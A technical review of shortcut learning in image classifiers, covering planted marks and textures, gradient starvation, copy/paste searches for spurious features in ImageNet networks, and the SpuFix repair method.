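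As the share of training dogs with the square rose, the network soon began to label marked ships "dog", but it continued to recognise unmarked dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the square. The researchers plot accuracy on both kinds of test picture as curves and don't state the share at which either error begins.

They attribute the difference to the fact that no ship had the square in training. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose the three classes are equally large and a share q of the dogs have the square. Every training picture with a square is then a dog, however small q is. Among the pictures without a square, the proportion of dogs is (1 − q) / (3 − q). The last column below gives the effect of a missing square on the log-odds of "dog" against "ship", which is the natural logarithm of 1 − q.

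| Share of dogs with the square | Dogs among pictures with the square | Dogs among pictures without it | Change in log-odds when the square is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 32.2% | −0.05 |
| 50% | 100% | 20.0% | −0.69 |
| 85% | 100% | 7.0% | −1.90 |
| 95% | 100% | 2.4% | −3.00 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | no limit |

Suppose the animal itself gives "dog" a margin of 3 over "ship". When half the dogs are marked, a missing square reduces the margin only to 2.31, which still means a 91% probability of "dog" if these are the only two options. A missing square cancels the evidence from the animal only when about 95% of the dogs are marked. But a square is perfect evidence for "dog" even when only 5% of the dogs are marked, because no ship in the training set has one. The network needs enough marked dogs to learn this link, but no training picture contradicts it.

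A network doesn't calculate these proportions exactly, and how it learns also matters. With the usual loss, each training picture pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the network gives that class. Once the network has learned the square, this factor might be only 0.01 for a marked dog with a P of 0.99, compared with 0.6 for an unmarked dog with a P of 0.4. The network therefore learns what dogs look like mostly from the unmarked ones, and even a modest number of them can prevent many misses.

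This also helps explain the single-pixel results. Malhotra and colleagues put a pixel in 90% of the pictures of every class, so a missing pixel was not evidence against any class, and the loss of about 20 points on clean pictures must have come from learning less about the objects. In the sheep experiment, both causes could have contributed. The network needed to learn little about sheep to classify the training pictures, and every training picture without a red square showed a cow.

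False alarms are therefore the more sensitive sign that a network has learned a mark. Testing only on clean pictures could miss the problem, as it would have in the experiment with the three-pixel line.

### Comparing network designs

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared convolutional networks and vision transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), an older design that treats a picture as one long list of pixels. They used two datasets of digits, one of clothes, and CIFAR-10. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, less than 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, in a position that depended on the class.

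All three designs were nearly perfect on test pictures with the square and much less accurate without it. On all four collections, this gap was largest for the vision transformers, smaller for the MLPs, and smallest for the convolutional networks. No test picture paired the square with a scene from a different class, so these results only show how the models miss the correct class when the square is absent.

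The ranking may say more about this particular mark than about the designs. The square looks the same in every class, so only its position is informative. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and is therefore less suited to using position, while a vision transformer usually receives a positional encoding, a set of numbers that tells it where each patch of the picture belongs. A shorter account of the work, by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, also reports tests of transformers without this encoding. Their gap was much closer to that of the convolutional networks. (The abstract suggests the opposite, that these transformers were especially dependent on the mark.)

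The size of the gap is also an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on the mark. A network that scores 100% with the square and 60% on clean pictures has a gap of 40 points, even if it would have reached only 60% on clean pictures when trained without marks. In that case, the square has not stopped it from learning anything. Comparing each network with a copy trained on unmarked pictures would have removed this problem.

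Spurious features affected transformers less than convolutional networks in some other tests, so the results with planted squares don't show that transformers are generally more prone to shortcuts. The carton watermark hurt a vision transformer much less than a ResNet-50 of similar accuracy. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks on three benchmarks, provided they had been pretrained on enough data.

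Suhail and Sethi also varied the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. The gap was larger at a high rate for all three designs. They suggest that fast training favours whatever is easiest to learn, while slow training gives the network time to pick up features of the object. However, they also found that the gap widened as training continued, so a network with a low learning rate may have a smaller gap partly because it is at an earlier stage of learning.

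### Training a network to use the object

If researchers know where the object is in each training picture, they can try to train the network to rely on it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested several versions of this approach, called explanation-guided training, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* They placed pictures of clothes on CIFAR-10 photographs and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The cue matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. The remaining pictures had a cue from another class, so these networks, unlike those in the earlier experiments, were trained on some conflict images.

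The researchers trained ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. In the main test, the cue matched the class 10% of the time, the chance rate for ten classes, so about 90% of the test pictures were conflict images. They also tested the object alone and the cue alone on a plain background.

Without guidance, ResNet-18 was more accurate on the square alone than on the object alone, even when the square had matched the class in only half of the training pictures. For backgrounds and colour casts, it was more accurate on the cue alone than on the object alone only when the cue was highly reliable. Results on the square alone don't show how often it would determine the label of a full picture.

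Each form of guidance adds a second penalty to the ordinary loss:

| Name | What the added penalty encourages |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Giving the right label to a copy of the picture that contains only the object |
| Uncertainty | Giving every class the same probability when a disc covers the object |
| Invariance | Keeping the heatmap from highlighting anything outside the object |
| Alignment | Making the heatmap match the object's outline |

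Sufficiency worked best, clearly improving accuracy on the main test for the square and for highly reliable backgrounds. It also usually made ResNet-18 rely more on the object and less on the cue. It helped less with colour casts, because cutting out the object does not remove the tint on it. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive there, but their gains were small and inconsistent. Uncertainty rarely helped. The vision transformer gave broadly similar results, with less room for improvement.

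The gains were modest. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the penalties on heatmaps by at most 1.6. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the main test. Guidance also often lowered accuracy on pictures where the cue was as reliable as in training, which is expected when a network stops using a cue that usually gives the right answer.

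Sufficiency probably works for the same reason that unmarked dogs prevented misses, because it gives the network examples that can be classified only from the object itself. Invariance and Alignment leave the cue in every picture and change what the heatmap highlights. They increased the share of the heatmap that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average, but the labels changed little. A heatmap centred on the object is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using the mark, especially if its training rewarded such heatmaps.

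## How reliable and how visible a cue must be before training adopts it

Most of the planted marks described so far predicted their class perfectly, because no training picture of another class carried them. Cues that arise by accident are usually less reliable. Park and colleagues varied reliability by assigning a texture to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and laying a texture over every picture. Each picture received its own class's texture with probability p, the match probability, and otherwise received another class's texture.

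The texture covers the whole picture, so it competes with the object in every cell of the feature map, while a patch occupies a few cells of its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which cues a network learns than about how strongly a small patch affects classification relative to its surroundings.

### Match probability with frozen encoders

Park and colleagues express the cue's reliability as mutual information, the number of bits that the texture reveals about the label. For K classes it is

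I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p) / (K − 1)]

With ten classes, a texture that matches the label with probability p = 0.10, the chance rate, carries 0 bits of information about the label. It carries 1.72 bits at p = 0.75 and 3.32 bits at p = 1.00, where it fully determines the label.

In the first version of the experiment, the researchers used frozen encoders, which are networks whose weights stay fixed while training adjusts only a linear classifier on their features. The results below are averages over six pretrained networks and the raw pixels. The middle columns come from conflict images, and the last column comes from pictures in which the object is almost invisible.

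| Match probability | Information (bits) | Chose the object's class | Chose the texture's class | Chose the texture's class, object suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 56.9% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 55.2% | 9.9% | 23.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 50.8% | 18.3% | 35.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 44.9% | 29.3% | 48.0% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 11.4% | 85.5% | 83.7% |

At p = 0.10 the texture does not draw predictions toward its class. The classifiers get 43.1% of the conflict images wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 4.8% of the images would be assigned to the texture's class.

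The first 1.72 bits of information that the texture carried about the class lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the remaining 1.60 bits lowered it by another 33.5. Log-odds explain the larger second drop better than bits do. In a classifier that weighs the evidence ideally, the texture shifts the margin towards its own class by ln[9p / (1 − p)]. At p = 0.75 the shift is 3.3, which a clearly visible object can outweigh. At p = 1.00 the shift has no limit, so an ideal classifier would always follow the texture. The linear classifiers did so in 85.5% of cases, less often than their training data justified.

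The researchers also asked whether degrading the training pictures would prevent the shortcut. It did not. With degraded pictures and a perfectly reliable texture, accuracy on conflict images was only 5.6%. One comparison shows how easily an ordinary test could miss this. A linear classifier on a vision transformer's features scored 89.4% on pictures with the training correlation when p was 0.50, and 89.1% when it had learned from degraded pictures with a perfect texture. On conflict images, the first scored 72.5% and the second 3.7%. (Degradation also hides the object, so reliability may not account for the whole difference.)

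### Training the whole network

Park and colleagues then trained two convolutional networks, a small one and a ResNet-18, from start to finish. The first phase of training used one of the five match probabilities, and the second used pictures in which the texture was highly predictive. The table shows the networks' choices on conflict images before the second phase and after its first epoch (one pass through the training data).

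| Early match probability | Before: object / texture | After one epoch: object / texture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% / 29.0% | 1.7% / 94.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% / 74.7% | 0.2% / 99.4% |
| 1.00 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

A single epoch removed most of the benefit of the early training. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture on every conflict image.

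These networks also adopted the texture at much lower reliability than the frozen encoders did. At p = 0.75 they chose the texture's class 74.7% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the frozen encoders. The frozen encoders already had good object features from pretraining, while these networks had to learn theirs and hadn't learned them well. Even the best group recognised only 30.5% of the objects in conflict images. A network that can barely recognise the object is most accurate when it follows a texture that is right three times out of four. Better-trained networks might take longer to adopt the texture, but they probably still would, since VGG-16 came to rely on the planted pixel even after training on clean pictures.

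### A fainter or stronger overlay

The results above are for an overlay strength of 0.35. Park and colleagues repeated the frozen-encoder experiment at three other strengths. Each cell gives the share of conflict images assigned to the object's class, followed by the share assigned to the texture's class.

| Overlay strength | p = 0.10 | p = 0.75 | p = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70.4% / 3.3% | 62.1% / 18.9% | 28.2% / 60.3% |
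| 0.25 | 62.2% / 4.3% | 51.7% / 24.9% | 15.8% / 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 56.9% / 4.9% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 11.4% / 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.0% / 5.6% | 38.3% / 34.3% | 7.8% / 90.3% |

The p = 0.10 column works like a control paste because the texture there is equally visible but uninformative. Accuracy still falls by 18 points as the overlay gets stronger, but the texture's class gets only its chance share of the errors, so the loss must come from obscuring the object. At p = 1.00, the texture's share rises from 60.3% to 90.3% as the overlay gets stronger, although the texture's reliability never changes.

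### Predictivity and availability

Reliability alone can't explain which features a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training set, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

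Their synthetic task varies the two separately. Each example starts as two numbers, z(s) for the shortcut and z(c) for the core feature, the one the network should use. The sign of each number gives the correct label in a chosen share of examples, which is that feature's predictivity. Both numbers then go into a list of 100 input values:

x = a(s) × z(s) × w(s) + a(c) × z(c) × w(c)

Here w(s) and w(c) are random vectors of length 1, and a(s) and a(c) set how large each feature is in the input. Doubling a(s) makes the shortcut more available but adds no information about the label.

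The researchers trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 examples and tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers, which conflicted in many cases. They measured how much more closely the network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for a statistically optimal classifier, because even an optimal classifier gives some weight to a second informative feature.

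When both features were 90% predictive, the network relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, deeper networks relied on the shortcut more than shallower ones did. Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias.

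Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Under several approximations, such a network relies more on whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, 85% to 1.04 and 60% to 0.25. The network therefore relies more on an 85% feature than on a 90% feature once the 85% feature is 1.24 times as large, while a 60% feature has to be about five times as large. The difference in reliance appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so I think the rule gives the direction of the bias but not its strength.

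One experiment tested the effect of size using pictures of a circle and a square placed at random. Two numbers, each predictive of the picture's class, set the shapes' colours. The square covered 400 of 50,176 pixels, and the circle was one to five times as large. As the circle grew, a ResNet-18 relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. When the circle was four times the square's size, the network relied on it too much even when it was less predictive than the square. Both shapes are local cues, since even the largest circle covered only about 4% of the picture.

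A similar pattern appeared in composites of birds on land or water backgrounds. Although the bird was 99% predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much more steeply than an optimal classifier's would as the background became more predictive. Making the bird larger made the network rely on it more, as did removing parts of the background, taking out the background's colour, blurring it or adding noise to it.

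None of these tests varies contrast alone. Wolff and Wolff (2022) come closer in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They took pictures with the outline of one object and the texture of another, and faded the textured background towards white. The more it faded, the less often an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the texture's class. But they faded only the test pictures, so the result doesn't show how contrast affects what a network learns. Park and colleagues' overlay tests are better evidence about training, because the overlay's strength also varied during training.

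Wolff and Wolff also trained ResNet-18 on classes defined by pairs of simple features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. When features from two classes appeared together, the network tended to choose the class whose feature covered more pixels, whether that feature was a shape, a colour or a texture. Varying a circle's hue between images made the network less likely to choose the circle's class. A copyright tag that always looks the same therefore has an advantage over a horse, whose pose varies.

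### How an easy cue slows the learning of a harder feature

A network that learns the easy cue first could in principle learn the object afterwards, but pictures it already classifies correctly from the cue contribute little to further learning. As with the marked dogs, each picture's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

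Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures in two classes. The object always indicates the correct class, and an easy cue indicates it in 950 of the pictures.

1. At the start, P is 0.5 for every picture. Each picture pushes the network towards using the object with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 500.
2. The cue is easier to extract, so its contribution to the margin grows faster than the object's.
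3. Once the cue contributes 2.94, the 950 agreeing pictures have a P of 0.95 and push with 0.05 each, or 47.5 in all. The 50 conflict images have a P of 0.05 and push with 0.95 each, which also makes 47.5.
4. For the cue, these two pushes cancel, and it stops growing. For the object they add up, but only to 95, less than a fifth of the original 500.

The share of the original push that remains is 4p(1 − p), which is 75% at p = 0.75, 19% at p = 0.95 and 4% at p = 0.99. At p = 1 there are no conflict images to counteract the cue, and the push shrinks towards zero. This fits the steep drop that Park and colleagues found between p = 0.75 and p = 1.00.

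Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, though either feature is enough to identify the class. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they proved that if a tenth of the examples have the second feature, a network can be 99.99% confident about the first feature but at most 72% confident about an example with only the second. They also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, worse than guessing.

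In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case of simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the simplest useful feature. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. On two synthetic datasets, scrambling the simplest feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, while scrambling all the others did not affect accuracy. The simplest feature was enough for perfect accuracy, so the result corresponds to p = 1 and may not hold for less reliable cues.

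Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, tested the mechanism by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, so that the network could not become very confident from the easy cue alone. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a colour that matched the label in 80 or 90% of the training pictures and in 10% of the test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the new penalty. Tests with the colour alone showed that the network had still learned the colour but was less confident about it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

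The 23.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels correctly, and colour was more predictive. They also used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty.

Li, Kumar and Pathak provide more direct evidence in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), where they measured the gradients of a text classifier during training. The gradient from examples that fit the spurious correlation soon vanished. The gradient from the exceptions started high but eventually decayed too. A network can memorise a few exceptions individually, after which training on them no longer helps it learn the harder feature.

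A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs of each class look like and chooses the label that makes the input most probable. It can't rely on the cue alone because it has to account for the whole input, and its gradients did not fade. On composites of birds and backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst combination was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary ResNet. The generative network was much larger, but larger ResNets did no better than small ones.

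### What the XOR theorem proves

Many proofs in this area replace the network with a simpler, nearly linear one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead directly analyzes a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers together, adjusting the weights after each batch of new examples, with the usual loss for two classes.

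Each example is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two entries, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither entry predicts the label by itself. The third entry is the cue, which differs from the label in a share λ = 1 − p of the examples. The other entries are random. The cue is one entry among many, rather like the single planted pixel.

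The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and very few exceptions, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. After a number of steps proportional to log d divided by the learning rate, the network is almost certain to be nearly 100% accurate where the cue agrees with the label and nearly 0% accurate where it disagrees, with these accuracies approaching 100% and 0% as d grows. Earlier work had shown that a network of this kind learns XOR from about this many examples when there is no cue, so the cue causes the failure rather than a shortage of data.

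The proof follows the weights through two main phases. At first, the weights for the cue and for XOR both grow exponentially, but the cue has a large head start because it is informative on its own. Later, once the cue produces large margins on most examples, its weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

The theorem leaves open whether the network would learn XOR with more training. It also applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows. In simulations with 100 entries and more exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR but also kept the cue, in a separate group of units.

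For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that XOR catches up at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × ln[(1 − λ)/λ], where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so catching up takes more than four times as long at 1%. A modest number of conflict images in training could therefore make a large difference if training runs long enough.

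### Why two comparisons of network designs disagree

Park and colleagues also compared a small convolutional network with a small attention model, a relative of the vision transformer, on handwritten digits with textured strokes. After early training at p = 0.25 and then one epoch with a highly predictive texture, the attention model recognised 95.4% of the digits in conflict images and the convolutional network 63.3%. When the texture was perfectly reliable from the start, they recognised 48.0% and 3.2%, respectively. Suhail and colleagues found the opposite ranking when the position of a white square gave the class. Their transformers lost the most accuracy when the square was missing.

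The most likely reason is that, in each comparison, the design that relied more on the cue could extract it more easily. Transformers can use the square's position more easily than convolutional networks can, while convolutional filters are well suited to detecting a local texture anywhere in a picture.

The tests also measure different errors. Park and colleagues used conflict images, while Suhail and colleagues removed the square, so a network could do badly on one test and well on the other. Training history may matter too, since an attention model that changes little in one epoch would keep more of what it learned at p = 0.25. But neither this nor the texture's lower reliability in the first comparison can explain the model's lead when the texture was perfect throughout. Perhaps the shapes of these simple digits were unusually easy for that model to extract.

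Park and colleagues warn against ranking network designs from their results, and another of their experiments supports this. On synthetic shapes with a highly predictive texture, a small transformer recognised 3.8% of the shapes in conflict images and a small convolutional network recognised 5.6%. To find out whether the cue or the test explains the disagreement, researchers would have to train the same networks on both the texture and the square, and test them on both clean and conflict images.

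## Pieces of photographs pasted into other photographs

ImageNet networks learned the cues in this section, like the carton watermark, without anyone planting them. The cues are ordinary things such as baseballs, cats and bird feeders. Researchers had to guess which object a network might link to which class, then tested the guess by pasting a photograph of the object into other pictures or by finding photographs that show the object but nothing from the class.

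### How an atlas suggested a baseball

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network's label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label became "baseball". The idea for the test came from a map of the features of InceptionV1, the network also known as GoogLeNet. They built the map in four steps:

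1. They ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network and recorded the features at one random position in each.
2. A program arranged the million lists of features on a plane so that similar lists lay close together.
3. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the lists in each square, and generated an image that makes the network produce roughly that average.
4. For each square, they estimated how much its features add to the logit of every class. In the last layer before the logits this is simple addition, as in the model of adding up the cells.

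A plot comparing two classes arranges the images by how much more each one supports the first class than the second. In the plot comparing sharks with grey whales, one image on the shark side resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. This image supported "baseball" more than any other class.

To see why the size of the ball matters, suppose the small ball adds 2 to the "shark" logit and 5 to the "baseball" logit, and the larger one adds four times as much to each.

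| Picture | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale alone | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Whale with small ball | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Whale with large ball | 10 | 17 | 20 |

The shark label depends on both the scene and the ball. A whale in the sea already looks a lot like a shark to the network, so a little extra evidence from the ball is enough to change the label. Only the large ball fully overrides the scene.

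The researchers also changed the network's label from "snorkel" to "scuba diver" by pasting in a piece of shiny metal, which the network seems to confuse with an air tank. Pasting in noodles changed "frying pan" to "wok", but worked less well. The noodle error probably does come from a spurious correlation, since the researchers suspect that ImageNet has more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Shark photographs presumably contain few baseballs, so the baseball error is of a different kind, in which the network uses one feature for two things that look alike.

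Carter and colleagues then tried ten pieces for each pair of classes on 1,000 training pictures of the original class, with patches of random noise as a control. The pieces changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 pictures, or 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size. These rates are high, but people had picked the class pairs and objects because the map looked promising. The researchers note that not every comparison reveals such a piece.

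### A traffic light on a bee

The atlas shows which features support a class on average, whatever else is in the picture. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for features that work on a particular kind of scene. They adjusted an image generator's internal values until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 label pictures of bees as "fly", regardless of the patch's position.

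A patch optimised by computer can work through patterns that people don't notice, so the researchers used these patches only as hints. The patches for bees contained coloured balls that reminded the researchers of traffic lights, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The output went from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly". The probability of "fly" was at most 45% before, so its log-odds rose by at least 3.7. This is a large effect, but the original label was easy to change because its probability was only 55%.

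For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried up to ten natural pieces on 50 pictures. The examples they show, and the average probabilities beside them, come from the six pictures (12%) where the piece worked best. The researchers call this part of their work a proof of concept.

The paper's baseline for its optimised patches is more informative about scene context. The optimised patches covered a sixteenth of the picture, and for comparison the researchers pasted ordinary photographs of the target class onto random pictures at the same size. The target class had a mean probability of 0.24%, so its probability can have exceeded one half in at most 1 picture in 200. If a real photograph of a class almost never overrides a random scene at this size, an object merely associated with the class is unlikely to do so.

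### Searching a quarter of a million photographs

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the person who looks for a resemblance with a program called SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

1. It optimises 30 synthetic patches that turn the first class into the second, and keeps the best ten.
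2. It runs these patches and 265,457 ordinary pictures through a ResNet-18 and compares their features just before the last layer.
3. It takes the 300 pictures most similar to any of the patches, leaving out those for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten.
4. It pastes each of the 300 at random places into the 50 validation pictures of the first class, and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability the most.

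Each piece covers about 15% of the picture. The success rate is the share of pictures that receive the target label with the piece, minus the share that receive it without the piece. The researchers searched from each ImageNet class to the five classes that the network most often confused with it, for a total of 5,000 pairs. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, searching from clothes to traffic objects such as fire engines.

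| Pieces | Number | Share that succeeded on at least half of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all ten pieces for each pair | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best piece for each pair | 5,000 | 19.3% |
| Unrelated classes, all ten pieces for each pair | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Choosing similar classes made this kind of success about 70 times as common, and reporting only the best piece nearly tripled the rate. The factor of 70 is only a rough guide because the clothing and traffic classes were not a random sample. The threshold for success matters even more. If a single changed picture counts as success, the search succeeded for 4,999 of the 5,000 similar pairs and 87 of the 100 unrelated pairs.

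The success rates also reflect some luck, because the researchers don't mention using new pictures for the final score. If 300 pieces all had a true success rate of 10%, the luckiest would probably score about 24% on 50 pictures. Luck of this size can't make a piece with a true rate of 10% work half the time, but it can lift one with a true rate of 40% above 50%.

As a control, the researchers cut pieces from the centre of pictures of the target class and screened them just as strictly. 10.4% of these pieces succeeded on at least half of the pictures. The associated objects came fairly close to that rate, but some of them were hardly spurious. For example, to change the classification from hippopotamus to Indian elephant, the program selected pictures of African elephants.

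Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) repeat these results in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* and divide the flaws into two types, much like the noodles and baseball examples. A cat on an envelope produces "carton", presumably because cats sit in cartons in the training pictures. A black and white bird produces "killer whale", apparently because of how the network represents black and white shapes.

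The same paper shows that a planted patch can be much stronger. The researchers pasted a smiley face into 1 in 3,000 training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures to "bullfrog", and trained a ResNet-50 for two epochs. Pasting the smiley face into validation pictures then made the network classify 95.8% of them as "bullfrog", although the face covered only 8% of the picture. This is probably because the scenes in the altered training pictures conflicted with the "bullfrog" label, so the network learned directly to ignore the scene. Cats in ordinary training pictures of cartons appear together with a carton, so those pictures don't train the network to ignore the scene.

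Planted patches can also test whether a search method finds a cue known to be there. The researchers planted 12 cues and showed people what nine search methods, including SNAFUE, had produced for each. People then tried to pick the planted cue from eight options. On average, they chose correctly no more than half the time with any single method, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network has no such cue.

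### Photographs with a bird feeder and no hummingbird

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for real photographs that contain a cue but not the class object, instead of pasting the cue in. They then checked whether the network still output the class.

To find the cues, they used class-wise neural PCA. The last layer of a network multiplies each feature by the class's weight and adds up the products. Neuhaus and colleagues collected the list of products for every training picture of a class and subtracted the class's average list. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions v(1), v(2) and so on, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Each direction makes its own contribution to the logit:

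α(l) = (sum of the entries of v(l)) × (the picture's deviation from the average along v(l))

logit = constant + α(1) + α(2) + …

In a network with two features, a picture's products might exceed the average by 1 and 3. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the deviations along them are 3 and 1. Multiplying each deviation by the sum of its direction's components gives contributions of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and −0.2 × 1 = −0.2, which add up to 4, the same as 1 + 3. A direction often corresponds to a recognisable group of pictures. For "hummingbird", one direction responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training pictures.

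The researchers applied this to a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen disturbances. For each of the 128 main directions of a class, they started from a grey image and changed it slightly to raise α as far as possible. This produces recognisable objects, whereas an ordinary network would give meaningless noise. They kept the ten directions whose images gave the class the highest probability. For each direction, a person looked at the image, the five training pictures with the highest α and their heatmaps, and marked the direction as spurious if all of them centred on something other than the class object. Reviewing all thousand classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious directions in 233 classes remained.

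For 100 of these cues, the researchers searched a collection of 9 million photographs for pictures with a high α. They kept 75 pictures for each cue. For each picture, two people had to agree that the class object was missing, and at least two of four networks had to predict the class. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, includes pictures of graffiti without a freight car, eucalyptus without a koala, and flags without a flagpole.

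Because of that last condition, the collection can't show how often a feeder by itself triggers "hummingbird". In a small check without the condition, the researchers collected ten photographs each of feeders, of canals and buildings without a gondola, and of US flags without a pole, all chosen without using any network. The disturbance-resistant ResNet-50 assigned the cue's class to 6, 8 and 7 of them respectively (21 out of 30). This rate is high, but the check covered only three well-known cues and used the network in which the researchers had found them.

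Neuhaus and colleagues report that the feeders appear only in the "hummingbird" class, so a small share of the training pictures was enough to cause false alarms, as with the marked dogs.

### Removing a cue's contribution

Once a person has marked a direction as spurious, a repair is easy. SpuFix, the method that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts the direction's contribution whenever it is positive:

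new logit = old logit − sum over spurious directions of max(α, 0)

The method requires no retraining. To repair a different network, it uses the direction in that network's features that has the highest correlation with α over the training pictures of the class.

The researchers measured the effect with the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that the network assigns the class a higher probability for a random picture of the class than for a random picture with only the cue. A network that ignores the cue should score 1.

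| Network | Accuracy before and after | Mean AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance-resistant ResNet-50 | 57.4% / 56.8% | 0.630 / 0.763 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.2% / 81.2% | 0.851 / 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 84.8% / 84.8% | 0.803 / 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, a network with attention | 87.1% / 87.1% | 0.882 / 0.907 |
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 89.8% / 89.8% | 0.919 / 0.925 |

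In the first network, the repair raised the AUC for "bookshop" from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the repair, a shopfront without a bookshop usually got a higher probability for "bookshop" than a real bookshop did. In the check with 30 unfiltered photographs, false labels fell from 21 to 7. The repair lowered this network's accuracy by 0.6 points, but some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason. In many test pictures of a "puck", for example, no puck is visible after cropping.

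For most other networks, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, but the gains were also small. The marked directions belong to the first network, and their counterparts in the other networks are only approximate.

A classifier can also have a high AUC and still produce many false alarms, because AUC depends on how pictures rank by their probability for a class, not on which label each picture receives. A version of ConvNeXt-L gave the label "quill" to more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill, but its AUC for "quill" was 0.93 because it gave the real quills even higher probabilities.

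### What a paste adds and what a photograph leaves open

A photograph of a feeder in a garden contains little that points to another class, so it resembles the cue-alone image of an insertion test. It shows that the cue is enough to produce the label, but gives little evidence of how much opposing content the cue could outweigh. Leaves or red flowers may also have contributed to the label, since there is no copy of the same garden without the feeder. Many of the photographs that the search returned for "hummingbird" showed red flowers.

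A few of the photographs are natural conflict images, with bees on the feeder. All four networks output "hummingbird" for these, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues show two such pictures but don't report how often this happens.

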